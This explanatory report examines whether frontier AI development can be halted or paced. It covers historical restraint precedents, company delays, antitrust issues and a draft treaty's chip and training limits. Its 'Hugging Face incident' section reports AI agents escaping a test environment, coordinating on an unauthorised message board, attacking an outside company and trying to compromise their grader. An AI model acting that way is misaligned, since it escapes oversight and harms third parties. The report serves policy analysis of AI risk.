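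Nuclear weapons had much more military value, and attempts to keep them from spreading to a second power failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how scholars have interpreted this failure. Some stress that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, while others stress that a rival won't accept a plan that locks in the leader's advantage.

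The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their nuclear arsenals until 1972, when each already had thousands of warheads. The first agreements froze the number of missile launchers and restricted defences against missiles. Each country monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellite images showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, so both countries put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. The satellites did reveal one large violation in 1983, when the United States found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile defence treaty prohibited it. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

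From 1987, new treaties let inspectors visit missile bases and required cuts in weapons. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. But the United States left the treaty on missile defence in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of violations, the one on medium-range missiles in 2019. The last major treaty expired in February 2026. Neither the United States nor Russia ever gave up the ability to destroy the other. This record supports the idea that hostile powers can check each other's conduct, but it includes no case of a great power giving up a weapon it thought decisive.

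### Refrigerants and mirror-image bacteria

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of governments ending a profitable technology almost everywhere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments first agreed to halve production and then to end it, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The protocol restricts trade with countries that stay out, and a common fund helps poorer members pay for switching.

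Governments report their own production, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, which no government can hide. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again once the source was public. So the monitoring worked, though it took about six years. The agreement also had an advantage that AI lacks, because chemical companies could develop substitutes that did the same job, and some of the firms that lost the old market expected to profit from the new one.

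The most recent case of restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Their proteins and DNA would be built from mirror images of the molecules used by all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support the attempt, unless strong evidence of safety emerged.

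The scientists' argument against making mirror bacteria resembles the case for stopping before superintelligence. In both cases, building even one could endanger everyone, so nobody can safely test the danger that way. But holding back on mirror bacteria sacrifices little, because chemists can make mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without making a living mirror cell. It's also too early to count this restraint as a success, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought one was at least a decade away.

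### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, collects cases closer to the AI companies' situation. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that someone could have expected to gain a great deal from but left alone because of harm to other people or ethical concerns. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three of them, and the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares the three.

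One technology that has been held back is geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It might prevent $1–10 trillion of damage a year at about a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. Another is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and US safety rules have made plants about ten times as expensive to build. A third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but researchers ran the first one only after several vaccines had been approved.

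Heninger's cases suggest several ways restraint lasts. Regulators take the blame when they approve something harmful and get little credit when they approve something good, so they are inclined to refuse. Restricting use can also slow a technology's development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protest from about 1970 cut the number of new plants and what companies learned from building them. Accidents also have a lasting influence; opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. A taboo within a small scientific community can be powerful but fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years.

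AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness of these examples is that the benefits were large but no single actor could collect them. Everyone benefits from a cooler planet and from the cleaner air that nuclear plants bring. Pfizer could not have charged for the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved. But an AI company can sell a better model as soon as it is ready.

### Where frontier AI falls

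The table compares the main cases on five features that plausibly affect whether restraint lasts. The ratings are rough judgements, and those for AI describe the situation in late 2026.

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | High, but years away | Uncertain | A few laboratories | Low | Safer experiments |
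| Human cloning | Very low | None | Many laboratories | Low before a birth | Fertility treatment |
| Embryo editing | Moderate, growing | None | Many laboratories | Low before a birth | Embryo screening, for most couples |
| Biological weapons | None | Limited | Many states | Very low | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| US–Soviet missiles | None | Very high | Two | High for silos, low for warheads | Weapons outside the treaties |
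| CFCs | High | Low | Chemical firms in many countries | High, but slow to trace | Good |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | Uncertain | None yet | Low | Mirror molecules |
| Nuclear power plants | High | Low | Many states | High | Coal, gas, renewables |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High, perhaps decisive | A few companies, mainly in two countries | High for data centres, low for algorithms | Partial: existing and specialised AI |

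Frontier AI's value is the biggest obstacle to holding it back, because no other technology in the table combines very high profits with very high military stakes. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for a global halt, accepts that there are no perfect precedents and that the technologies in earlier cases often had only modest short-term benefits. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers technologies that could raise economic output tenfold, and finds almost no record of regulating them because few, if any, have ever existed. This lack of precedent also means that history can't prove such a technology unstoppable.

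The small number of developers capable of frontier training is the most encouraging sign that a halt could work. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. Frontier training needs such facilities, but demand for it is very high, and decisions about it rest mainly with two governments, in Washington and Beijing. The US–Soviet treaties suggest that limits can work even with two decision-makers.

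Visibility is harder to judge. Anyone can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine. Size alone will also become a less reliable guide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need only about 400 of them.

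Advanced AI has better substitutes than missiles do, but worse ones than CFCs had. Existing models and specialised systems could provide some of what people want from more capable ones. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to their book on superintelligence, would allow medical AI under oversight. But a specialised system wouldn't replace the general model that a government hopes will give it a lasting military lead.

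The five features don't cover how much cheating the world can survive. Sandberg observes that no ban he examined was completely effective. He Jiankui's experiment, the factories emitting CFC-11 and even the Soviet germ programme all broke rules without causing a global disaster. With most of these technologies, harm grows with the amount of use, so a ban that prevents 95% of use has mostly succeeded. If one superintelligent system could kill everyone, a ban with the same record might fail completely. AI Impacts makes this point about nuclear power, one of its own examples of success. Those who expect AI to do damage gradually, through many systems, have less reason to worry about an imperfect ban.

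### Selected cases, small profits and mere delay

These examples can't be used to estimate how often restraint works, because they were selected. AI Impacts looks for technologies that people resisted, and Kelly left out bans that are still in force. Maas replies that popular memory is biased the other way, toward weapons that were built. History books cover those but give rejected weapons a footnote at most, and historians may assume that the rejected ones would never have worked. His own list includes radiological "death dust", bombs 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started.

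That last figure is impressive, but some of the states that gave up the bomb were protected by an ally's. Maas also concedes that governments dropped some projects because of cost or infighting and gave little thought to danger. The examples still refute the claim that no useful technology has ever been stopped, but no group of rivals has yet given up a technology that each of them expected to bring quick profits and a decisive military advantage.

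Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that superintelligence is not such a technology, because nobody can profit from a system that kills everyone. This is a good answer for anyone who already shares their view of the danger, but the models that come before superintelligence are still profitable. Maas thinks AI mostly lacks the features that made earlier technologies easier to hold back, including a long and uncertain development path with nothing profitable along the way.

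Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of something that already exists, because the designs of an existing technology are available and its benefits are clear. This difference favours a halt, since stopping the next generation of models is the easier kind of task, at least until somebody builds it.

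Supporters of a pause often want only a delay, so Kelly's remaining point, that bans only postpone a technology, weakens their case less than it seems to. The 1974 moratorium lasted seven months, long enough to hold a conference and agree on containment. Embryo editing has been delayed much longer, and safer methods have appeared in the meantime. Even Kelly accepts that a delay can be useful if something better appears before it ends.

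The reply is weaker for people who want a halt lasting decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes such a halt, says that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A delay must also bind every developer near the frontier. Italy could avoid the risk of accidents at its own nuclear plants by not having any, even though France kept building them. But an American pause that China ignored would not protect Americans from a Chinese superintelligence.

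## What companies can do on their own

A leading developer can slow down for safety work without anyone's agreement and still stay ahead, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead over the nearest rival. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the gap between one American company and the next seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

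### How much time a lead can buy

Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't get around this limit. Suppose a company is nine months ahead and halves its speed while its rival continues as before. The rival draws level after 18 months. By then the company has made nine months' worth of progress, so it has gained nine months, exactly what it would have gained by stopping. In general, if the lead is *L* months and the leader works at a fraction *r* of its normal speed, the rival catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months and the leader gains *L* months whatever *r* is. (This assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. A rival that mostly copies would take longer to catch up.)

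A company can use up its lead only once, so the timing of a pause matters. The "surgical pause", proposed in the 2023 debate, would come just before dangerous AI arrives, and it depends on the company still having its lead then. A thief who copied the model's weights could erase that lead overnight, so a company planning such a pause has to protect its weights early.

A single American company could gain a few months this way. If all of them slowed down together, they could gain as much time as the whole American lead over China. Amodei hoped for more than that in September, when he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also wanted to keep the American lead. Both are possible only if China also slows down or falls further behind, and he supports controls on chip exports to China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*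 (2026), an opinion article in The New Indian Express, points out the tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

Leading companies can also influence their rivals without stopping development. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". A company publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and its responsible practices attract talented recruits, which gives competitors a reason to copy those practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that rivals copy the race to superintelligence along with the safety practices, and he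 considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

### Pledges and the employees' letter

Anthropic's safety policy once included a firmer commitment, a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the idea that a company can use its lead to slow down, but it makes the commitment weakest when competitors are close behind.

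In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a software engineer's critique of the company, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The offer changed nothing on its own, but it would matter if a government or a treaty could make the others comply.

The next month, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that asks the US government to back international work on tools for pacing. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also wanted laboratories to start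 designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI lost control of some of its models that July, while testing how well they could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment they were supposed to work in, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026).

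Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack. The incident was one of Amodei's two reasons for pacing. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

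Il Foglio recommends more modest measures: certified test environments, tight limits on what each agent can reach, fast reporting of incidents and full liability for negligent releases. It questions whether fixing a badly configured test requires a global agreement on the pace of technology. That is a good answer for this incident, but it is less convincing if companies keep finding such failures only after the damage, because more capable agents could do much more harm before anyone noticed.

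### What the companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic held back both training and releases in 2026:

| Company | Period | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | Release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| OpenAI | August | Training on its newest models | Just over two weeks |
| OpenAI | From September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Less than two months |
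| OpenAI | October | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent; GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead |
| Anthropic | November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause affected GPT-6 Astra, and the company also put its largest planned training run on hold (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, 2026). Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, 2026). The September pause followed another escape from a training environment. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

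A company that withholds a model from release loses sales and may lose customers, but unlike a company that holds back training, it can use the model itself, including to develop the next one. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by withholding Mythos. That may be true of its commercial lead, but outsiders can't tell how much the decision slowed its research.

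Anthropic's latest delay affects part of its training. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January to better secure the model's weights and work on alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow. Smaller research projects continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (2026), and the company has put off the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

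Losing six weeks would use up much of a lead of a few months, but it would offset only a small part of Anthropic's recent speedup. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If progress stopped completely for six weeks and then resumed at the doubled speed, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

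The company doesn't claim to have stopped. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), when critics pointed to the models it had released since September, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors have in some countries. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, in training as well as in finished models, and could publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. (The White House accord of September, which both companies signed, recommends similar steps.)

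In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. This could be as narrow as a ban on plainly dangerous uses of AI or as broad as a general pause, with shared tests and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement in between. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), Amodei thought a general pause was unlikely any time soon because it would be hard to verify and some countries might cheat.

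By November he was asking for a law that would require companies to assess the risks of a frontier model when they started to train it or use it internally, as well as when they released it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block them. The law would also make embedded evaluators compulsory and impose a waiting period to limit how quickly a new model could help build its successor. A regulator would block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

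The plan would rely mainly on the thresholds to control the pace of development, but they are its least developed part. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers them to caps on compute and would let a qualified agency set them, but proposes no values. Without values, it's impossible to say whether the law would have stopped any model so far, or how long a company might have to wait at a threshold.

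### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because developers can change the odds by being careful.

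Mowshowitz replies that Amodei explains neither why he thinks safe development is possible nor how he would find out if he were wrong. A company can keep a promise to stop only if it can recognise when it should. The argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

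His public statements on pausing differ. In January he agreed with Hassabis that a pause by all competitors would be better for the world. In November he called pausing undesirable, and two of his three reasons apply even if every country takes part. He may have meant a short pause in January and an indefinite one in November, but the difference matters to any government that wants to know what Anthropic would support.

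### What the waiting periods add up to

Anthropic has begun a small version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law to set the period at 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend it substantially.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculated how much time 14-day waits would add. If self-improving AI is six generations away from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, waiting 14 days at each generation would add 84 days, less than three months. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days over the same six generations, or roughly 12 to 18 months.

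Both results are generous, as Häggström says of his own. They assume that research stops during each wait, but a company could continue its research with the previous model. If that research goes at half the speed the new model would allow, the time gained is also halved, to 42 days under Anthropic's rule and 180 to 270 days under the law. The number of generations is a guess, and Häggström thinks six may be far too many.

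At full strength, the legal waiting period would provide about the extra year or more that Amodei wanted in September. It would also use up all or nearly all of a 12-month lead over China if Chinese companies didn't have to wait. A longer delay therefore depends more on China slowing down too.

Häggström first compared Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do, and he objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait alone. Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step" and an experiment. His reluctance to go further is explained by the fact that a company only a few months ahead could lose most of its lead in a single 90-day wait, but if the danger is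 as great as Häggström believes, keeping the lead isn't worth the risk.

The proposal that an AI company stop development on its own is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". A company that stopped alone would delay the field by a few months at most, so supporters must hope that the shock of a leading laboratory giving up would move governments or rivals to act.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

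Also on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They proposed that companies agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

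OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. In pretraining, a model receives a penalty for predicting the next token badly. Its perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its average penalty over a long text, so a better predictor has a lower perplexity. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, its perplexity is 5, as if it were choosing at random among five equally likely tokens.

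OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity as a measure on 22 November and published the company's own scores, although they help competitors see where it stands. Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method, an improvement that a compute limit would not capture. Amodei welcomed the proposal as a step towards a common measure.

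Comparing companies would be harder. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total penalty of 40, but one divides it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. Their average penalties per token are 1.6 and 2, so their perplexities are about 5.0 and 7.4. Measuring the penalty per character would remove this difference, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

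A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the company's progress between them came from post-training and from models that reason before answering. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as nearly equal. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more useful now, though it would still miss gains from post-training.

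OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Researchers now monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that models write out. Brockman has warned that this may stop working as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Amodei would give the decisions to a government agency, while OpenAI's proposal relies on shared standards and gives government no specific role. OpenAI was more definite three years earlier in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested limiting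 the yearly growth of frontier capability and said that an international authority would probably need to inspect the largest projects.

### Can outsiders check, and who benefits?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its stock market prospectus of 26 October, as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches believes that the company did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but Anthropic is still the only source for the length of the delay. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and hasn't said that anyone records which projects use a new model.

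The company's answer is embedded evaluators, who could in principle inspect such records. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators may also depend on the company they are checking. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026). Amodei concedes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and this is his main argument for a law.

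Critics suspect the law would mostly help Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, described the call for pacing as an attempt by established companies to shape the rules. Amodei answers that his law would apply only to frontier companies. That would protect a start-up with a modest product, but a company trying to catch up with the leaders would face the same tests and waiting periods with much less money. The objection is strong against fixed costs such as paperwork. It is weaker against the waiting period, which hurts the leader most because it delays the best model.

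Anthropic's lobbying has given its critics better evidence. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety laws. Two days later, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part on state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed.

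Some people also suspect that talk of danger is good for business. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after it had gone public. The rise suggests that investors weren't worried about the delay's cost, but it doesn't show what they thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock at the same time.

### The antitrust problem

Companies could gain more time by slowing down together, but American law may forbid it. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their effects, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement only to develop AI more slowly could fall into the first group, where a safety justification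 would probably not make it legal. The firm thinks a court would see an agreement to fund safety research together very differently if each company set its own timetable.

Some lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and that existing law protects such agreements, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026). John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made things harder for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety procedures and let any delay follow from those.

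In September, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law with the Justice Department, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). But by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

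Antitrust officials accept some cooperation between AI companies. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet laboratories that have concerns, and a 2014 policy statement allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026) cautions that this statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can be fairly confident that they may warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but agreeing to delay their next models would be legally risky.

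A law that imposed the same waiting period on every frontier company would avoid the problem, because the companies would no longer need to agree among themselves. But in his November essay, Amodei named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit he wants.

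## What a halt would have to control

A government that wanted to stop frontier development outright would have to control chips, training runs and research, and perhaps finished models too. Controlling only one wouldn't be enough, because developers can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of another. Better algorithms let them train an equally capable model on fewer chips, and a finished model that is good at research might find those algorithms.

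The right controls also depend on how far development has gone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that limits on training matter less once somebody has trained a dangerous system. Governments would then have to restrict inference, which is much harder. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The main plans for a halt therefore concentrate on training, and try to stop it before anyone builds a model too dangerous to use. (Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. He is not the Matthew Barnett who doubts that AI companies face a coordination problem.)

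### The chip supply chain

Chips are easiest to control at the factory. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the part that does the arithmetic. TSMC then packages the logic chip with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it running. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), no alternative to TSMC's packaging exists at a comparable scale.

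TSMC depends in turn on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and a single German firm, Zeiss, supplies the mirrors. The Berkeley professors Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday write in Mint that one machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

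A handful of governments could therefore license or stop the supply of new chips. This would affect developers quickly, because manufacturing is already becoming the main limit on how fast they can add compute, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports.

China is the most likely exception. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian says that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. He says it is trying to make everything at home because the United States and its allies have cut it off from parts of the supply chain. If it succeeds, a halt on chip production would need China's agreement.

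Controls on production also don't affect chips that developers already own. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes the bill. A construction ban alone would still let American companies train new models in their existing data centres.

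Nobody knows exactly where all the existing chips are. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. The smuggled chips might be enough for a run of that size if somebody could gather them in one place, though the comparison is rough because newer chips are faster than H100s. For a halt, the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the world's total.

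Only small data centres are easy to hide. Authorities could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s without much trouble, but they might miss one with 1,000, and sites with fewer than 100 would be even harder to find. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* therefore overstates the problem when it argues that governments should concentrate on chip factories because data centres are easy to hide.

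### The draft treaty's limits on training

These estimates come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues published in November 2025. It contains the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would limit the total number of operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

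| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7 days | Up to 2 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years | 2 minutes to 3 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years | More than 3 hours |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited | More than 73 days | More than 17 minutes |

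The ban would start well below the present frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit, for its R1 model, released in January 2025. Fithian's estimate implies that training Astra took about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, if its chips were only as fast as H100s. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to allow for better algorithms and because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

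A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to hand over the training code and give officials access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

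The separate limit for older models is meant to keep developers from continuing to improve existing frontier models. It may be the weaker of the two limits, because so much recent progress has come from post-training, and 10²³ FLOP is enough for a good deal of it. Inspectors would also have to count a series of short runs on the same model as one long run, or developers could stay under the limit by splitting up the work.

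A developer could also get around the limits through distributed training, which spreads one large run over many clusters in different places, each too small to need monitoring. This is difficult today because the chips in a training run exchange a lot of data, but Google researchers and others keep publishing methods that need less communication. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Lowering the size would mean monitoring more people, and a skilled evader might disguise the traffic.

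### Registering the chips that exist

The treaty would apply to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every country would have to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and register the location, type and quantity of their chips. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

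Factories could continue to make AI chips only if inspectors could track each chip from production to installation. The United States and China could also agree to limit annual chip production, so that neither could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

The 16-chip threshold is a compromise. It exempts nearly all individuals, and a cluster that size would need two years to reach the prohibited level of training, but such a low threshold is hard to enforce. By the drafters' own estimates, in an appendix to the treaty, authorities would register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by about the hundredth day, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. The 120-day deadline therefore looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters.

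The most important chips to control may belong to governments. Barnett warns that a state expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand, and that armed forces may refuse to declare chips in secret data centres. A state with no hidden chips would still have to convince its rivals that it had none, which is more a problem of verification than of registration.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

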